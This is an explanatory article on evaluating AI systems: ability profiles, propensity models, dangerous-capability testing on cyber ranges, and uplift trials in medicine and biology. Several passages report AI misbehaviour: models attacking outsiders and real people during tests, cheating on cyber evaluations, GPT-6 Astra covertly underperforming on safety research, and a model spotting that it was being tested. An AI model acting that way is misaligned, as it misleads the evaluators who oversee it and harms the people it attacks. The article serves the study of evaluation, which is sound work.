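Each figure is an average over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The last two rows come from the preprint and the others from the *Nature* version. Teachers use Bloom's taxonomy to classify learning goals. Word embeddings represent the words in a question as lists of numbers. Two captions in the *Nature* supplement appear to swap new tasks and new benchmarks for the taxonomy and single-rating rows, and the table above follows the order in the rest of the paper.

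The fine-tuned model, which took 300 hours of training on a specialised chip, matched ADeLe on familiar tasks but fell behind it on new ones. The embeddings did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because they had learned which words went with easy questions in the old benchmarks. Ratings on general scales carried over better, as we would expect if they describe something different tasks share.

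ADeLe's lead over the fine-tuned model on new tasks is small, however, at 0.811 to 0.788. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a commentary on the preprint, calls the gain on this measure marginal and the calibration more impressive. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, the model succeeds on about 70% of the items that the predictor gives a 70% chance of success. On new tasks, ADeLe's predicted chances were off by about 2 percentage points on average and the fine-tuned model's by 7.5. Calibration matters to a company deciding which jobs to give a model, because the company needs to know how many failures to expect as well as which jobs are riskier.

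ADeLe looks less impressive against a single difficulty rating, for which GPT-4o scored the difficulty of each item from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues say that ADeLe beats this rating and the other taxonomies by a large margin. That is fair for familiar tasks, where ADeLe leads the single rating by 0.109, but on new benchmarks the lead shrinks to 0.048. A rater could therefore get most of what ADeLe can predict about an unfamiliar benchmark from a general impression of difficulty. The profile still improves the predictions somewhat, and it can explain a failure in a way that a single number can't.

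Microsoft also says that predictions for models such as GPT-4o are about 88% accurate on new tasks. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on familiar tasks. That score measures ranking, so it doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were correct.

### Combining several demands

The example of (1, 2, 4, 2) against (0, 4, 1, 0) leaves out how to combine three comfortable margins and one shortfall into a single prediction. With a discrimination of 1, the item response formula gives separate chances of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their average is 67%, which would suggest that the system will probably succeed. Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting without any training, by taking the geometric mean of the separate chances. Without the guessing term, that gives 52% here, which does not predict failure either. The best training-free formula reached 0.757 on the measure in the table, well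 below the random forest.

Prunty and colleagues' August 2026 study of workplace tasks includes an explicit rule for this step. For each capability that an item demands, they subtract the demand from the system's capability to get a margin, $m_k$. Capabilities that the item doesn't need drop out. The margins then combine as

$$z = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} e^{-\tau m_k}\right)$$

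and the chance of success is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Here $K$ is the number of capabilities the item demands and $\alpha$ is a constant that raises or lowers every prediction. The number $\tau$ (tau) determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the formula averages the margins. When it is very large, only the worst margin counts, as when someone with excellent spatial reasoning can't drive because they never learned to use the pedals.

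In the example, two capabilities drop out and the margins of the others are −2 and 3. If $\alpha$ is zero:

| Setting of $\tau$ | How the margins combine | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Plain average | 62% |
| 1 | Mostly the weaker one | 21% |
| Very large | Only the weaker one | 12% |

The choice of rule can therefore turn a probable success into a probable failure, even when everyone agrees about the abilities and the demands.

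Simulations helped Prunty and colleagues choose $\tau = 1$. They invented 20 agents with known capabilities, generated the agents' answers from the formula, and checked how well the method could estimate the capabilities from those answers. With $\tau$ at 1, the correlation between true and estimated capabilities averaged 0.84 across eight capabilities, and the lowest was 0.76. This shows that the method can recover capabilities if systems fail in the way the formula assumes. Prunty and colleagues leave the question of whether real systems fail that way for later work.

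They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 items from existing benchmarks. Recalling facts, using language and understanding people were generally the strongest capabilities. Planning actions, reasoning about how to use things to reach a goal, and keeping track of objects were the weakest. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out in planning, reaching level 4.25 compared with 2.37 for the next best system. This ranking of capabilities should be treated with some caution, because the study doesn't assume that a given level is equally demanding on every scale.

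### Why a suitability score is not a pass mark

To find out which capabilities jobs require, Prunty and colleagues surveyed employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to sales, and kept 410 of the 539 responses after quality checks. Respondents chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper, picked the five capabilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among them. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and knowing how to carry out procedures got the most points for nearly every activity.

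The study gives each system a suitability score for each activity by taking an average of the capabilities in the system's profile on a logarithmic scale, weighted by these points. If a system is at level 4 in language and level 2 in planning, and employees give language 80 points and planning 20, it scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6.

Suppose employees divide their points the same way for telling customers the opening hours and for negotiating a contract. The system scores 3.6 for both activities. The points measure how important language is compared with planning, but not how much language ability each activity needs. Similarly, someone could know that leg strength matters four times as much as balance in the high jump without knowing the height of the bar.

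Prunty and colleagues say they would have preferred to rate the demands of workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the benchmark items, but most jobs have no collection of written tasks to rate, and asking employees to rate every task would take too long. They recommend using the scores to choose what to try first, then running a pilot.

Employees may also overlook abilities that every competent adult has. Few people would spend any of their 100 points on remembering that a box is still there after someone closes the cupboard, but keeping track of objects was the six systems' weakest capability overall. A survey of human workers is therefore likely to give too little weight to requirements that employers can't take for granted in an AI system.

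### Are the capabilities real?

Researchers infer a language model's capabilities, such as logical reasoning, from test results because they cannot measure them directly inside the model. A different choice of tests might well have led them to identify different capabilities.

Some evidence supports this suspicion. Prunty and colleagues also began with 18 capabilities, but not the same 18 as ADeLe. They dropped two, including one for attention and self-control, because GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash hardly agreed on how much each item demanded them. They merged the remaining 16 into eight because items that demanded one capability tended to demand certain others as well. They note that demands can occur together without being the same. A different set of benchmarks might have kept some of the merged capabilities separate.

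ADeLe's ability estimates also depend partly on the test items. Adding copies of hard science questions leaves a model's estimated science ability unchanged, as in the Llama example. But if someone added new level 4 science questions that also demanded level 4 logic, a model weak in logic would get more of them wrong, and its estimated science ability would fall. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in how they select items.

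The ability estimates for strong models also depend on an assumption. The rubrics stop at "5 or more", so the researchers complete the curve by adding an imaginary level 20, where every model is assumed to score zero, and giving it half the total weight in the fit. Any ability estimate above 5 therefore depends partly on that point. ADeLe already had too few questions hard enough for the strongest models in the study, such as OpenAI's o1, and those models are now old. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10, for the hardest items.

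Models may not have separate capabilities at all. Researchers have used factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Soon afterwards, Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor. Zhou and colleagues think the results most likely differ because the two groups analysed different models.

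Even a strong general factor wouldn't show that there is only one capability. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 16, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, a collection of models ranging from tiny to enormous will show high correlations between almost any two abilities. Separating two abilities requires looking at models that are ahead in one and behind in the other.

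ADeLe found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to write out their reasoning did better at logic, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. This was true even of quite small models that had been trained to imitate a larger one and had limited knowledge. A single factor can't easily explain this pattern, though the result on other minds rests on only about 300 questions.

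The most practical way to test whether a capability is real is to see if it predicts results in new situations, and the evidence on this is mixed. ADeLe's accuracy in predicting o1's results fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while its accuracy for GPT-4o fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Six of the ratings did almost as well as all 19 on new benchmarks, so the other 13 are more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. The new benchmarks were also still written questions with answers that a computer could mark. An agent that browses the web for an hour faces other demands, and ADeLe's scales don't fully cover even navigating an environment. Its profiles therefore support predictions about other written questions much better than predictions about what an agent will do.

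With better prompts or tools, the same model might also clear a higher bar, which matters most when evaluators are looking for dangerous abilities.

### Propensities

All the formulas so far assume that more ability never hurts. That assumption fails for propensities, as with the gambler who could be too cautious or too reckless. Evaluators usually measure a propensity by counting how often a behaviour occurs, as AISI's researchers did with Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that this rate depends on the mix of situations in the test, just as a benchmark score depends on the mix of questions.

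Their method, published in February 2026, gives each item a band of acceptable propensity instead of a single difficulty. The chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = A \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta - b_l)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(b_u - \theta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is now the strength of the system's propensity, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the band. The first fraction is the ordinary item response formula, and it penalises a system for having too little of the propensity. The second is its mirror image and penalises too much. If $b_u$ is infinitely high, the second fraction equals 1 and only the capability formula remains. A capability is thus a special case, a trait of which a system can never have too much.

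The width of the band depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a system prefers red to blue and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red could lead it to the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference would. The first item has a narrower band, but an unbiased system should get both right.

Without the factor $A$, the formula would give too low a chance of success in narrow bands. If a band were one unit wide and $a$ were 1, even a system exactly in the middle would succeed only 39% of the time. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore set $A$ so that the chance of success in the middle is always 100%, and make the curve steeper for narrow bands so that the chance at the limits stays close to 50%. In the gambling example, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more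 caution. If $a$ starts at 1, a system at −1 always chooses well, a system at either limit does so 54% of the time, and a system at 3 does so only 4% of the time.

As in ADeLe, a language model reads a rubric and sets the limits for each item, here on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers tested four propensities: preferring red or blue, seeking or avoiding risk, seeking or avoiding company, and giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. They wrote easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. They then pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other.

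The method could measure how far each propensity had shifted, and estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. But a tendency is much easier to measure in a model that someone has pushed towards red than in one with a slight tendency of its own, and a preference for red is very different from a willingness to deceive a stranger. To use the method on conduct like that of Mythos 5, evaluators would need a rubric for that conduct and realistic situations in which the model didn't suspect it was being tested.

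## How is a model tested for dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network. The evaluator picks one harmful task and tries to find out how much of it the model can do at its best, whereas an ability profile like those in ADeLe describes a model's general strengths.

The practice took shape in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes. The paper considers harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It lists nine capabilities that could contribute to such harm, including a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, deceive people, persuade them, acquire weapons and spread copies of itself.

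Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluators to ask both what a model could do and what it would tend to do. When a criminal uses a model to cause harm, the model needs only the ability, because the criminal supplies the intention. Harm that nobody asked for, like Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer, requires both the ability and the tendency. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or it misbehaves by itself. This rule is cautious because it doesn't count good behaviour in a model's favour, but good behaviour is hard to measure, and a little fine-tuning can undo it.

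### From a route to harm to a decision

The evaluator starts by describing the steps that could lead to severe harm. Suppose a gang wants to extort money from a hospital by shutting down its computers. It has to get into the hospital's network, move from the first computer to the ones that matter, shut those down and collect the ransom. If the gang has a 50% chance at each of the four steps, it will succeed about 6% of the time. If a model raises the chance to 90% on one step, the gang will succeed 11% of the time, and if it does so on three steps, 36%. But if the gang has only a 1% chance of collecting the ransom, the same help with the other three steps gives a total of 0.7%. The evaluator therefore looks for steps that stop attackers today and that a model could make easier. Narayanan and Kapoor criticized OpenAI's biological study for testing a step that was already easy.

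Next, the evaluator builds tasks for those steps. Written questions require the fewest resources. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so the result can be marked automatically. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that even expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack takes dozens of steps across several computers. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack.

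The evaluator then tries to get the model's best performance, with good tools, plenty of computing time and no refusals, a step called elicitation. The result is compared with a threshold. The company sets this threshold in advance because, once it has a finished model to sell, it has a strong motive to judge any result acceptable. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, add safeguards, restrict access or stop.

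In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it was testing its safeguards more heavily because early results were strong enough that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's highest cybersecurity level. Anthropic had reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave significant help with weapons.

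OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more. In the company's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would probably get through at least once. OpenAI applies stricter rules to accounts it considers high-risk, which should make repeated attempts harder.

### Where companies set their thresholds

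OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each has two capability levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

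A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, without human help, in many real-world critical systems that are hardened (configured to resist attack). Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company also sets lower thresholds that trigger a warning before a model reaches the critical level.

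Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Early versions of Anthropic's policy tied each capability level to the protections it would require. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

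Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The July version separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap and its risk reports, some of which go to outside reviewers. GovAI thinks, on balance, that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place commitments it won't follow. That is reasonable, but it makes outside scrutiny harder, because an outsider can easily check whether a company applied the protections that a fixed threshold called for, but has to judge the argument in a risk report.

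All these thresholds are written descriptions, and no test matches them exactly. A company can't test a model by having it attack "many" real power grids, so someone there has to judge how closely a simulated target resembles the systems in the description.

### Why these domains?

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. These criteria keep the list short enough for the company to test each domain properly, but they also exclude many dangers, including severe ones that nobody knows how to measure, harm that builds up slowly, and fraud that costs a great many people a little money each.

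OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", for which it is still developing tests and has not yet set thresholds. They include working autonomously for long periods, undermining safeguards, and deliberately underperforming in tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked domain in which a high level of capability triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that was persistently deceptive but poor at hacking would therefore not trigger them.

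Persuasion is the most disputed omission. OpenAI's original framework tracked it, but the 2025 version leaves it to other measures, such as restricting the use of the company's products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond to much of this risk but doesn't think that excuses OpenAI. He notes that the old Critical threshold described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and that capability would seem to count as severe.

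Measurement doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. In December 2025, AISI published large experiments in *Science* on how persuasive models are, and Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. The companies have made different judgements about whether manipulation belongs on the list of dangers.

### AISI's cyber ranges in 2026

Cybersecurity has the fullest public record of testing of any domain. AISI's test range The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The builders deliberately left a route through the network, and nobody was defending the network during the tests.

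With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. In April, with a budget of 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 with the same budget. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

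The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. It adds that, in AISI's view, these skills increasingly come from general improvements in programming and autonomy, without developers training for them. This is a good reason to test the model itself, since a company trying to improve a model's programming could also make it good at hacking.

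The table also includes Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy, the subject of AISI's December report. The figures for GPT-5.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
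| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | Cooling Tower | None |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Counting steps is useful for models that don't finish. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, which the agencies had considered the strongest open model in June. The later steps are harder, so the difference in step counts understates how far Kimi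 K3 was behind the US models.

### Zero Energy

By the autumn, AISI needed a harder test. It spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

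The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held the research. They started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had no internet access or human help. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the GPT-6.2 Astra test to 10 to 13 November, shortly before the model's release.

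GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models also devised and tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

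GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so an evaluator can be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. But those conditions differed from a real attack in several ways.

The most serious difference came from a configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, so the result is much better evidence about what the models can do inside a network than about whether they can get into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

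Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, watching for intruders. AISI had to switch off one set of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Other differences may have made the attack harder. The network was small, with no real users to trick and none of the neglected old equipment found in most organisations.

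Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security quotes him as saying it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks by themselves.

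AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. The results fit the second description of that level well, because the models had only a high-level goal and worked out for themselves how to reach it. The evidence is weaker for "hardened targets", because the models had a head start and faced no defenders.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that people spent five months building the test. Some coverage wrongly suggested that people had needed those five months to do what the model did in five hours. Nobody has published how long human attackers would need to pass the test.

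OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November despite rating it Critical, the highest level in its framework. The company added tighter safeguards for high-risk cybersecurity requests and reserved a more permissive version for approved security professionals. When OpenAI published the framework in 2025, critics complained that it did not yet say what the company would do about a Critical model.

Results from tests with safeguards off also matter for open models, since people who download them can remove the refusals. Haigh expects open models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

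### Why success proves more than failure

A single successful break-in shows that a model can break into that network under those conditions, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it needed more attempts, more time or better tools.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. In a test with 12 runs, like AISI's, it would fail every run 54% of the time, and the evaluator might report that it can't complete the attack. But an attacker needs only one success, and 50 attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one. At $168 each, those attempts would cost $8,400. Attackers can also try many targets.

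The first test of Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower is an example of an uninformative failure. AISI wanted to know whether the model could attack industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to get through first. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at industrial attacks, and the newer version completed the range.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. AISI later found that the same model got through Zero Energy every time, so its failure on the Elite challenges did not mean that well-protected targets were safe. The two results don't conflict, because the tests involve different work, but they show that it is risky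 to generalise from a failure on one hard test to other hard tasks. The difficulty labels also aren't entirely reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges (17%) than on Easy ones (14%).

A success can also mislead. The evaluator may have left an unintended way to pass the test, as AISI did, or the model may have cheated. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read the record of what a model did before counting a success. A false success usually leaves evidence in that record, but a failure can look exactly the same whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out.

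### Getting the best out of a model

As with GPT-6 Astra, the set-up made a large difference to GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, the model scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An evaluator with only the standard set-up would have concluded that the model was still far from solving the benchmark.

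To find out the worst a model could do, an evaluator should use whatever software works best with that model, because an attacker will. A standard set-up, which gives every model the same tools, is fairer for ranking models, but fairness doesn't matter for this purpose.

The computing budget also affects how dangerous a model appears. AISI found that Mythos Preview's results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so an evaluator who set a limit of 10 million to save money would have stopped at least half of its successful runs long before the end, and the model would have looked much less dangerous.

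Turning off safeguards is part of elicitation too. If a model refuses to attack a network, the evaluator can't tell whether it has the skill to do so. Only the developer can easily supply a version without refusals, so outside evaluators depend on the developer's cooperation. An evaluator can also fine-tune a model on examples of the task to bring out abilities that prompts don't.

No amount of effort can establish that a model has reached its limit. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI says it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even for the models that succeeded every time, AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI did not measure how much these models could help a human attacker, which would require a trial with human users.

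### Models that do less than they can

Elicitation becomes much harder if the model holds back. In *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the prompt presented the work as safety research and about 16% when presented as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed Astra's underperformance.

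These were not dangerous capability evaluations, and OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. But a test of hacking or weapons knowledge could easily raise such doubts too. If a model then did worse without saying so, the evaluator would underestimate its capability. Models may also recognise tests. For example, an agent inside AISI's isolated test environment worked out which organisation was running it.

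Evaluators can detect underperformance by comparing a model's results on matched tasks, as OpenAI did. For example, an evaluator could give a model the same programming task once as part of an attack and once as routine maintenance, and look for a gap in performance. This only works if the model performs to its full ability on at least one of them.

### What a good test still can't settle

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their proposal. Evaluators can only test for routes to harm that somebody has thought of. Much of the harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how well people defend themselves. They warned that companies and governments might trust the results too much, and that a test could itself cause harm. The last warning proved correct three years later, in AISI's July incident, when agents attacked real people during a cybersecurity exercise.

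Some of these limits are easier to reduce than others. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, because models may soon solve every range without them. Such tests would show whether a model can avoid detection, which neither of AISI's main ranges did. They would not cover routes to harm that nobody has imagined.

Once a model succeeds in every run of a test, the success rate can't show whether the next model is better, and evaluators can compare models only on time and cost. This happened with the Zero Energy test the first time AISI used it.

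### Starting with cheap tests

Realistic tests are expensive, and most models don't need them. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose starting with cheap tests and moving to demanding ones only when the results justify it. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, and the paper addresses how much testing a regulator can fairly demand.

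One proposal for deciding which tests a regulator can require uses a three-part principle of EU law. First, a test must be suitable, meaning that it provides at least a minimum of useful information about the risk. Second, it must be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome test would be equally informative. If two equally informative tests cost €10,000 and €50,000, the regulator can't insist on the more expensive one. Third, the test must be balanced, meaning that its burden doesn't clearly outweigh what the regulator learns. The burden includes disruption to the company as well as money, and a large company can bear more of it than a small one.

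Mougan and colleagues judge how informative a test is by whether it is realistic, can detect meaningful changes in performance, relates to the risk in question, and follows good measurement practice. These qualities don't add up to a single number, and the researchers admit that nobody yet has a method for weighing them against the burden of testing, so much is left to judgement.

Their worked example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in public software. They compare three existing tests.

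| Test | What the model has to do | Burden | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit flaws that researchers inserted, with the relevant code pointed out | Low | Ruling out weak models |
| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of tasks under conditions closer to an expert's work | Higher, with several systems to set up | Seeing where a model fails |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit flaws in a larger and more varied collection | Apparently the highest | Measuring a strong model precisely |

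A regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval, which tells the model where to look. A model that clearly fails even with this hint is unlikely to succeed without it, so testing could stop there. Passing does not show that a model is dangerous, because real software comes with no hints. A model that passes should therefore go on to BountyBench and perhaps CyberGym. Evaluators continue testing until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

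Giving the harder test only to models that pass the easier one is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it relies on failures, which are weaker evidence than successes. The hint makes a failure more informative only if the model had good tools and was trying. A model that deliberately did badly on HonestCyberEval would never reach CyberGym. Evaluators could guard against this by sometimes giving the harder test to models that failed the easier one. Most of the effort would often go into building the test, since Zero Energy took five months to build, while 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price come to about $2,000.

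## Do results from testing the model carry over to people using it?

Researchers tested models directly, without human users, in both AISI's cyber ranges and ADeLe. Most people use a model by describing a problem in their own words, reading the reply and deciding what to do. Any of these steps can go wrong, so a model that gives the right answer in a test can still fail to help them.

### Medical advice

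*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) reports an Oxford-led randomised trial with 1,298 adults in Britain. Participants read medical scenarios and had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

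| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. Testing the models alone therefore greatly overstated how much they would help people identify a condition. The overstatement was smaller for choosing a course of action, partly because the models alone were not very good at that.

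Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find where information was lost. In 16 of the 30 they sampled, the person's first message left out details the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations, so about half of the loss came before the model's reply and half after. The replies usually suggested more than one condition, and people often failed to pick the right one.

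The models were also inconsistent. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues tried replacing the participants with a language model playing the patient, which would make the test cheaper. The simulated patients did better than real people and didn't predict where real people would fail.

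The participants weren't ill, which limits what we can infer about patients. Someone with a real headache knows things a written scenario leaves out and has more reason to keep asking questions. The three models also date from 2024.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models do very well on written biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading reasoning model beat 94% of expert virologists on one virology test. Risk assessors need to know whether a beginner with such a model could do the practical work.

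Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the making of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them.

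The trial had only nine successes, too few to detect a modest effect on completion. Other outcomes favoured the group with models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, although chance could explain the difference. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

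Zhang and Knight's team gave 57 novices written and coding problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, they also beat experts who had the internet but no models. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

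The plausible range for laboratory work thus ends where the range for written work begins. The two figures measure different things, but both groups had models of about the same generation from the same three companies, so the kind of work probably explains much of the difference. Even on written problems, the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability, and they benefited much less in the laboratory.

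The participants' chat records suggest some reasons. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often supplied wrong details in another task. In that task, people with models asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

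### The same advice for different people

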